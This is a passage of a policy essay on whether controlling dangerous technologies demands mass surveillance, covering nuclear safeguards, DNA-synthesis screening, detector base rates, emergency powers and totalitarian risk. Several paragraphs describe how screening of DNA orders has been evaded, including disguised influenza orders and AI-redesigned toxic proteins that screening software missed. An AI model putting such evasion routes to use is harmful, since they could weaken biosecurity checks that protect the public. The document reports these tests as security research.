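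Finally, it matters how many failures people can tolerate. A 99% catch rate is good enough for car theft, but far too low for a virus that could kill billions. If a system has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of stopping ten out of ten, but only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred out of a hundred.

| | Nuclear material | Synthetic DNA | Easy nukes |
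|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A few dozen governments | Many thousands of biologists | Almost everyone |
| Choke point | Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | None |
| Telling forbidden work from legitimate work | Hard inside a lawful plant, easy if the plant should not exist | Often hard, because vaccine researchers order similar DNA | Very hard |
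| Preparation time | Years to get the material, then days to months | Months for a skilled team | Hours |
| Tolerable failures | A few so far | Perhaps none for a pandemic virus | Some, but hundreds of people might try |

### The 1946 plan for uranium

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on the control of atomic energy, which appointed five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the chairmen of the committee and of the consultants.

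The consultants first considered letting every country develop atomic energy but not bombs, with inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected this idea. Reactors and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would constantly have to judge a government's intentions. Guarding a single enrichment plant of one type would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably even students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find such scrutiny as obnoxious as anyone else would.

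They also doubted that capable people would want the job, which they compared to serving on a Prohibition squad. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

This is an argument for premise 2, that partial controls leave someone free. But the consultants looked for a way to give the inspectors less to watch, rather than concluding that they should watch more people. The consultants' solution was to focus on uranium, because no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be turned into a nuclear explosive, but only with the help of uranium. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

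The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light" whatever reason they gave, so other governments would not have to wait for proof that the owner wanted a bomb.

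Countries and companies would keep the activities the consultants considered safe. These included using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and generating power with "denatured" fuel, which contained additives meant to make it useless for bombs. If a government seized the fuel from one such reactor, the consultants thought it might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which would give other governments that long to respond.

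The consultants shared the fear behind premise 4. They wrote that attempts to suppress inquiry lead to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars", and they left nearly all research unrestricted. They thought that controlling a metal could make it unnecessary to control scientists.

Nobody tried the plan. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before controls began, but the United States wanted the controls working first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Von Neumann's objection to world authorities fits this case well, since the two governments would have needed to trust each other before they could set one up.

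Some of the technical assumptions also turned out to be wrong. Uranium is much more common than people believed in 1946. Denaturing does not make plutonium safe, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with the grade of plutonium that power reactors produce. Modern centrifuges can enrich uranium in far smaller buildings than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The consultants had warned of this last possibility, writing that the great size of those plants was "not a law of nature".

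Nuclear weapons have a choke point at the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who thought that someone with enough plutonium oxide and explosives could get everything else for a crude bomb at a hardware store. Terrorists have not done this because they have no plutonium, and nobody knows an easy way to make it.

### Accounting for nuclear material today

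Governments eventually adopted a system closer to the one the consultants rejected. Countries run their own nuclear plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and tamper-evident seals.

The IAEA plans its work around two numbers. The first is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The second is the time it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. This is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that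 is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors therefore check the most dangerous material most often. The guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, as Murphy reports in *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says*. A government that had prepared everything else in secret could still make the parts between two checks.

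At most reactors inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. This is impossible at a plant that handles liquids or powders, so they do a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. A large plant for extracting plutonium can process about 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium was found to have built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors could not have proved that from the accounts alone. Governments can also cheat by falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant on the day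 of an inspection.

In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Almost nobody outside the nuclear industry notices these checks. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors worldwide, about as many as the consultants of 1946 wanted for one plant. Cameras and better instruments explain part of the difference, but the agency also provides less certainty than the consultants demanded.

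The worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had concentrated on what governments declared, so in 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives them more information and access to more places. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement, but the agency was confident for only 75 of them that there was no undeclared material.

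Inspectors also missed Iran's early work. The IAEA (2025) concluded that three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of an organized secret nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up some of the evidence and never credibly explained the nuclear material found there.

Finding a violation does not by itself stop it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a little plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors analyzed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. The method worked well, but North Korea blocked further inspections and later built a bomb.

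Force can even make inspection harder. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day Israel began bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), as of November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, and Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has since reported, in a document seen by the Associated Press, that it cannot say what the stockpile's size or location is.

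These failures support premise 2 but not premise 3. In each case a government hid its work or kept inspectors out, so inspectors needed more access to that government's sites. Surveillance of everyone in Iraq would not have given them that access, because Saddam Hussein's government would have controlled the cameras.

### DNA made to order

Many biologists now order the DNA they need instead of copying it from living things. They send the sequence to a company, which assembles the molecule chemically and mails it to them. This is useful for making vaccines but also worrying, because the genomes of many dangerous viruses are public. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000.

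The companies that make synthetic DNA are a natural place to stop dangerous orders. Those that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an expert reviews the order and may ask what it is for, since many matches are harmless genes that dangerous and ordinary organisms share. The company can then refuse the order and report the customer. In 2009 several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen orders by common rules, and its members say they have about 80% of the market.

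Tests have found serious gaps. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA, altered to be harmless, delivered to a London home. In a more thorough, FBI-approved test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Most of the companies either did not recognize the DNA or did not ask enough questions. However, the orders were legal and came from researchers with a good reason for placing them, so the test does not prove that a terrorist would have succeeded 36 times.

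AI has created another gap in screening. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported using AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, changing their sequences in ways that might preserve their function. Screening software missed many of the more than 70,000 designs. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs were dangerous.

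Screening by companies also does not address pathogens taken from a laboratory or from nature. Laboratories can also make their own DNA with benchtop machines. Manufacturers could build screening into these machines, but they would need to stop owners from disabling it.

In 2026 the rules are still mostly voluntary or tied to public funding. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require American companies to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

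If 39 of 40 companies screen perfectly, a determined buyer can go to the one that does not. This is premise 2 on a small scale. But the remedy is a law that covers all forty companies, with regular tests to make sure they obey it. The law would inconvenience some biologists but require nothing of the general public.

### What a detector for everyone would find

Suppose there is no choke point and a world government watches all 8 billion people. Among them are 8,000 plotters, or one in a million, a share Bostrom considers plausible. The government's software catches 99.9% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. No real system for predicting terrorism is anywhere near this good.

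The software flags 7,992 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

7,992 / (7,992 + 7,999,992) ≈ 0.1%

So about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the software is right about 99.9% of people. Almost everybody is innocent, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are plotters. The software also misses the other eight plotters.

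The false alarms might be manageable if the software screened everyone only once. If each took an officer a week to investigate, the work would occupy about 170,000 officers for a year, a small fraction of the world's police. But plotters can start at any time, so the software has to keep checking. If it judged everyone afresh each day with the same error rate, it would raise 8 million false alarms every day.

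A second test could help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the police investigated only people whom both tests flagged, about half of them would be plotters and about 8,000 would be false alarms, but about 16 plotters would escape instead of eight. If the police investigated anyone flagged by either test, probably no plotter would escape, but there would be 16 million false alarms. However, the tests' mistakes would probably be related, because a plotter who knew how to hide from one test could use the same tricks on the other.

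Whether eight escapes are acceptable depends on the weapon. Civilization would survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, though that would be the worst crime in history. If each released a virus able to kill billions, watching everyone would have failed. The software would need to catch about 99.9994% of plotters to have a 95% chance of catching all 8,000.

Bostrom is more optimistic. He thinks a state that used existing technology to the fullest could plausibly stop a considerable share of the threats from individuals and small groups, depending on what preparations those threats involve. Monitoring what people do with their hands might produce fewer mistakes than trying to infer their intentions. But it would still have to be almost perfect wherever a single failure would be enough to cause a disaster.

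The same software is much more useful at a choke point. If only 30,000 people buy a certain material, software with a 0.1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 30 of them, few enough for a small office to talk to each one.

### Learning less about people

Garfinkel (2018) argued that people too often treat privacy and security as a fixed trade-off. His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If the officer opens the bag, they see everything in it. A dog that perfectly detected bombs would reveal only whether the bag contained one. The owner could also check the search more easily, because they could see the dog and hear whether it barked.

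Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose the police know that one person robbed three banks, and want to find out whose phone was near all three. They could collect tens of thousands of records from nearby cell towers and search them for names that appear at all three locations. Secure multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several parties' data without revealing the data, could give them only those names. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had already used such a method to find tax fraud by comparing companies' private accounts.

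Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government could use it to prove it was following an approved procedure for choosing whom to search, without publishing details that would help people evade searches. Garfinkel thought similar methods could make arms inspections more acceptable, because a country could show that it was obeying a treaty without exposing unrelated military or commercial secrets.

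DNA screening already uses this idea. Customers want to keep their designs secret, and the list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both so it can compare them without revealing either.

These methods limit what the authorities learn, but they don't make a detector more accurate. Searches with real dogs can produce false alerts. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues told handlers that rooms might contain drugs or explosives, although none did. The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the 144 searches. Cryptography also doesn't determine which questions the police should be allowed to ask.

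Nielsen's proposal for "provably beneficial surveillance" is more ambitious, because he wants the whole system to guarantee people's liberties. He notes that surveillance agencies rarely divide their work among organizations with different motives, and often have no effective competition. A system could, for example, have one organization hold the data, another run the detector and a third approve each search, so that none could easily abuse it alone. Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple seem to have done to individuals, though they know far more about people than the East German secret police did. This shows that knowledge does not always lead to abuse. But Apple cannot arrest anybody, and the operators of a system for preventing mass destruction would need that power.

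The science fiction writer David Brin suggested a different safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can watch the feeds, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever people did, so he thought what mattered was who controlled them. He preferred to let everyone watch everyone, so that ordinary people could hold the powerful to account.

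The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that the same information is more useful to someone who already has power. If a police officer demands your identification, seeing the officer's does not help you much. He thought people needed both privacy from the government and openness about what it does.

Brin's idea works better against abusive officials than against secret weapon makers. Citizens who can watch the police may notice a beating, but few would recognize a dangerous experiment. And if everyone could see what the detector looked for, plotters would learn what to avoid and perhaps how to make the weapon. This is a good reason to combine public scrutiny of officials with Garfinkel's methods for checking a secret procedure.

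### Starting with the most powerful

All of these proposals still involve monitoring large numbers of ordinary people. Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Agents of Doom* (2021) that a few powerful organizations create most of the danger of a global catastrophe. These include militaries, fossil fuel companies and large technology companies. He therefore thinks oversight should start with them instead.

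Much of the evidence supports him. Nine governments hold all the world's nuclear weapons. The Soviet state ran the largest known biological weapons program. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute traced about 35% of the carbon dioxide and methane released from fossil fuels and cement since 1965 to twenty companies, though billions of customers burned most of the fuel.

Overseeing only a few organizations also keeps the number of false alarms manageable. A hundred laboratories can each have a full-time inspector, and it does little harm if many of the inspector's questions have innocent answers. Large organizations also employ many people, any of whom might report a violation. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection revealed more about the Soviet biological weapons program than years of watching from outside.

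However, it is politically much harder, because these organizations include the governments that would have to set up the oversight. A government can impose cameras on its citizens, but no one can easily force a nuclear power to open its laboratories. Kemp's argument covers who should be watched first, but not how to make them agree.

It also describes the present better than the future Bostrom fears. Small groups may later be able to build weapons that only governments can build today. Oversight of large organizations could still delay this, since they do most of the research that makes such weapons cheaper. Proposals to control advanced AI through the few companies that make the specialized chips it needs are based on a similar hope.

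### Cheap weapons from common materials

The hard case is a weapon that is cheap, quick to make from common materials, and so destructive that a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Nielsen calls such weapons "recipes for ruin". There would be no supplier to regulate, and the preparations would look like cooking or household repairs.

In *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) proposed a system that would look only for threats above a certain size. A student of information science replied that targeted controls would be more promising. For example, companies that sell synthetic biology products could keep records of their sales, as gun dealers in the United States must do for at least twenty years. Leong answered that such controls work tolerably well for guns but would probably fail once a single person could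 kill thousands or millions.

Both had a point. Sales records help only if the weapon requires something unusual that people have to buy. The student admitted that such records would work badly for cyber weapons, which people can write on any computer. But it would also be very hard to catch the people who write these weapons by monitoring everyone who owns a computer, since nearly all owners are innocent and skilled users could remove the spyware. The student thought strengthening computers' defenses would be better. That is a good answer for computers, which people can repair after an attack, but there may be no equivalent for a virus that kills people.

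No weapon of this kind is known to exist. If somebody discovered one, targeted controls could not prevent its use, so premise 3 would be correct on that point. But watching everyone might not prevent it either, because detection would have to be nearly perfect and the people doing the watching would need to know the recipe.

There might be more time than this suggests. Bostrom notes that a new weapon may at first require special equipment and skills, and that it could take several years before an average person could use it. Until then, the people able to use it might all be experts working in one type of laboratory, and screening job applicants there more carefully could substantially reduce the risk.

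## Whether such controls would become repression

Screening applicants to a virus laboratory restricts them, but few people would call it tyranny. Premise 4 claims that any system strong enough to prevent a dangerous technology would be a tyranny at least as bad as the danger. That can hardly be true of both a company that checks DNA orders and a government that films everyone all day.

### What turns monitoring into repression

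During the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore and Germany introduced phone apps that recorded which phones had been close to each other. Singapore's government said it would use the data only to trace infections, but it held the key that linked each phone's codes to a person. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data, and that they had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. Germany's app exchanged random codes that the authorities could not match to names, so there was almost nothing for the police to request.

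Whether such controls would become repression depends partly on what else their data could be used for. A government cannot learn who its critics are from an inspector's seal on a container of uranium. But the cameras in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would record a political meeting as clearly as they recorded someone making a bomb. Bostrom argues only for the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but laws, software and the people who control both would have to keep the cameras from being used more widely.

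People also need ways to stop officials who ignore the limits. A court can free someone the police wrongly arrested, and voters can remove a government. If both fail, people can leave. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to world government partly because nobody could "vote with their feet" against it.

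Monitoring could become repressive even if every official were honest. Bostrom suggests that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. They would lose their basic liberties even though the police were doing what the public wanted. A less accurate detector or a more frightened public would increase the number of innocent prisoners, so monitoring methods that reveal less about people solve only part of the problem.

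### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last very long. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

Caplan thought totalitarian rule ended in Germany, the Soviet Union and China largely by luck. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan saw every reason to think he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors were less committed to totalitarianism. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly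 normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of his control, and the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991.

Caplan rejects the common view that these systems changed because they had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He thinks new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

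In his view they lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen this for themselves. A regime could cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn little from other countries and fall behind them, until those countries could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without this problem, because there would be no freer country to admire or fear.

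Caplan was less worried about surveillance, because he thought that improving it would help a regime find dissidents but probably would not make the regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from party members who kept their doubts to themselves. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify these doubters, and drugs that extended a dictator's life could postpone succession indefinitely.

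He may have underestimated surveillance. Gorbachev recalled that on the night before he became the Soviet leader in 1985, he and his wife walked in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors. He told her that the country could not go on living as it was. If they had been wearing Bostrom's "freedom tags", a microphone would have recorded this, and a hard-line rival could have used the recording to stop his promotion.

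Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances:

| If this happens | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
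| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan called his main estimate guesswork, but comparing his numbers shows his reasoning. He considered lasting totalitarianism 250 times as likely if the world became one country as if the number of countries did not fall. On these figures, the danger comes mostly from political unification. Nuclear inspectors work in 190 countries that remain separate, so they should add very little to this risk. However, the estimates leave out tyrannies that cover only one country or last only fifty years, the kind that killed those 100 million people.

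Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but might not remain one, and that if it became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it to limit the damage.

Bostrom acknowledges this danger in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", where he writes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative that could prove better. He also expects that a world government would be more remote from its people than national governments are, and more likely to drift from the public interest.

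### Do emergency powers lapse?

Many people fear that governments never give up powers they acquire in a crisis. States of emergency are a test of this, because they temporarily give a government more power and its citizens fewer rights. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali studied 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. Governments were more likely to break the law after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution*. One possible reason is that these countries had stricter rules, which were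 easier to break.

Breaking the law in an emergency does not necessarily lead to lasting repression. Almost all pandemic lockdowns have ended. Even China, which had some of the strictest, abandoned its lockdowns in December 2022, soon after street protests.

States of emergency seem to endanger democracy. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 5% chance of eroding in a given year, a 59% increase would raise that chance to about 8%. Part of the difference may be because democracies already in trouble declare more emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

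The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries describes how this happens. Hungary has had one extended emergency after another since 2015, over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. The government often gained sweeping powers unrelated to the crisis. Turkey declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and ended it in 2018. By then the government had purged the courts, universities and civil service, and a new constitution let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan keep ruling by decree. A study that recorded only when emergencies began and ended would count Turkey's as lapsed.

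In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated, so the attempt failed overnight, and Yoon later lost office. The institute chose countries where democracy had already declined, so its study cannot be used to estimate how often emergencies end badly. The institute notes that many democracies have survived emergencies intact.

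Surveillance powers can also spread to other uses. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which made it easier for federal agents to get warrants to search a home and tell the occupant only later. The government presented the act as a defense against terrorism, although this provision covered other crimes too. In the 2013 fiscal year, the federal courts counted 11,129 requests for these warrants and extensions of them, of which 9,401 were for drug cases and 51 were for terrorism cases.

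Another part of the Patriot Act did lapse. The National Security Agency had used it to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013, Congress ended it in 2015, and the provision expired in 2020. The expiry date helped because Congress had to vote to keep the power. The rules for declaring an emergency also matter. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic human rights suffer more where governments can declare emergencies easily.

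### The danger from governments

The economist Alex Tabarrok objects that states have been the main perpetrators of mass destruction, so giving them more power may increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

The historical record supports him. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than many minor wars. Governments with too much power can also be bad at noticing danger. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news because it can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A surveillance state might therefore miss the disaster it was set up to prevent.

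One reply is that states killed the most people because only they had the means. Bostrom and Huemer worry about a future in which individuals have the means too, and we cannot infer from the past how individuals would then behave. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the danger from states as large as before. A measure that reduces the danger from individuals may increase the danger from states, and vice versa.

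A better reply to Tabarrok's objection is that some controls weaken governments. Inspectors who count plutonium make it harder for a government to build bombs, and a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders gives officials few new ways to hurt anyone. The objection is much stronger against a world police force. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild its arsenal. Everyone else would then depend on that authority never misusing them.

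### Fear as a road to world government

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and cofounder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, thinks a world state would most likely arise from fear of catastrophe. He made this argument in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to *Reason* magazine's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), based on recordings the magazine obtained, he said that the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whose rise begins the end of the world, will take power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising peace and safety. He described Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, among others, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who he said want a world government to stop science.

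This misdescribes Bostrom, who does not want to stop science and reaches no verdict on world government. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance is a good reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it does not refute it. Seventeen years before Thiel, Caplan similarly warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that later turned totalitarian.

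So far, frightened countries have mostly strengthened their own governments. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency. Many closed their borders, and rich countries competed for vaccines. The pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in 2025 explicitly denies the organization any power to order lockdowns. Fear of nuclear war was at least as strong in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on an authority to control uranium.

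Thiel could still be right that fear is the most likely route to a world state, even if no route is likely. A future catastrophe might also frighten people much more than COVID-19 did. But a catastrophe would surely frighten them more than warnings about one. If two engineered pandemics killed a billion people, voters might accept a world police force that they would reject today. Someone who shares Thiel's fear of a world state therefore has a reason to support modest controls that make such a disaster less likely.

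### Policing plutonium

Premise 4 concerns the tyranny that prevention might bring, but allowing a dangerous technology can also require a lot of policing, as Kurzweil accepted. In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power used this need for policing as an argument for prevention.

The nuclear industry planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and turn it into new fuel. Trucks would then regularly carry material that thieves could make into bombs. In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), the legal scholar Russell Ayres warned that this could lead to background checks, wiretaps and informers, and to pressure on courts and legislatures to stop restraining the police. If anyone stole plutonium, he wrote, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming.

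The journalist Robert Jungk went further in *Der Atomstaat* (1977, published in English as *The New Tyranny*), predicting that the need to protect nuclear plants would turn democracies into authoritarian states. An example soon emerged in West Germany, where the domestic intelligence service had broken into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the breeder reactor industry, and hidden a microphone there because it wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists.

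The political theorist Langdon Winner discussed Ayres's warning in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He conceded that no technology strictly requires a particular kind of society. But he expected that once the plants were running, people would easily find reasons to adapt social life to the plants' requirements.

The United States never fully tested the prediction. President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial plutonium recycling in 1977, mainly because he feared it would help other countries get bombs. The plutonium stayed in the used fuel, which is so radioactive that it would be very hard to steal. In this case, holding back the technology required less policing than allowing it would have.

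Britain and France went ahead with civilian plutonium programs. In 1976 Britain passed a law that let the atomic energy police carry guns. Its stock of civilian plutonium eventually reached about 140 tonnes, enough for more than 17,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. In France, armed guards escort trucks carrying plutonium about 1,000 kilometers from the extraction plant in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. In July 1977 a French police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a teacher, at a demonstration against a breeder reactor.

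The critics correctly expected armed guards, security checks and some abuse, but democracy did not collapse as they predicted. Britain and France still have contested elections and independent courts. In West Germany the press exposed the bugging of Traube, and the affair contributed to the interior minister's resignation in 1978. Protesters also helped to stop the country's planned plutonium industry, and a breeder reactor built there never operated. However, nobody is known to have stolen enough civilian plutonium for a bomb, so we do not know what a government would do to get it back.

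### Comparing the two risks

Since both allowing a technology and preventing it can lead to repression, calling a control system repressive does not settle whether to have it. It is worth having only if the expected loss from the catastrophe it averts exceeds the expected loss from the tyranny it adds:

p × C > q × T

Here p is how much the system reduces the probability of catastrophe, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be; q is how much the system increases the probability of tyranny, and T is how bad the tyranny would be. The money the system costs and the benefits of any technology it blocks also count against it. Even Caplan accepts this kind of comparison, writing that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action.

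Suppose that a worldwide surveillance system would require a single world government. If Caplan's figures are right, and if unification itself causes the difference between them, this would raise the probability of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%. Suppose also that the system would prevent three quarters of catastrophes, and that a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny would be equally bad. The answer then depends on how likely a catastrophe would be over the same long period:

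| | Greater danger | Smaller danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the system | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the system | 10% | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe risk averted | 30 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |
| Tyranny risk added | 24.9 percentage points | 24.9 percentage points |
| Is the system worth having? | Yes, narrowly | No |

Nobody knows whether 40% or 10% is closer to the truth, and the other assumptions affect the result just as much. If lasting tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe, the system is not worth having at either figure. Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Civilization could also recover from some of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, but people might never escape a stable world tyranny. But a catastrophe might also bring tyrants to power, and preventing it would remove that risk.

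The table makes worldwide surveillance look better than it should by comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose targeted controls alone could reduce the greater danger from 40% to 16% without unifying the world. Worldwide surveillance would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by only another 6 percentage points, but would still add 24.9 points of tyranny risk. It would be worth having only if the catastrophe were more than four times as bad as the tyranny. But if anyone could make the weapon from common materials, targeted controls might achieve almost nothing, and surveillance would then account for nearly all of the 30-point reduction.

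## Differential technological development: changing the order of inventions

Even if people cannot stop a dangerous technology forever, they may be able to have a defense ready when it arrives. Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause human extinction or permanent ruin, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

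Bostrom began from something close to premise 1. In his original paper, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he wrote that it is "probably impossible" to keep people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks this was too dismissive of bans. He compares a ban to the lock on his door, which benefits him even though it would not stop a determined burglar.

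### Inevitable, but when?

The claim that someone will eventually build every possible technology doesn't specify when, so a person can believe that a weapon and the defense against it are both certain to be invented and still care a great deal about which comes first. Bostrom therefore considers his principle of differential technological development compatible with the inevitability claim. Ideally the defense comes first. If it can't, people should keep the gap short, so that other precautions or luck may protect them until it arrives. Delaying a dangerous technology also helps if societies are getting better at handling such inventions.

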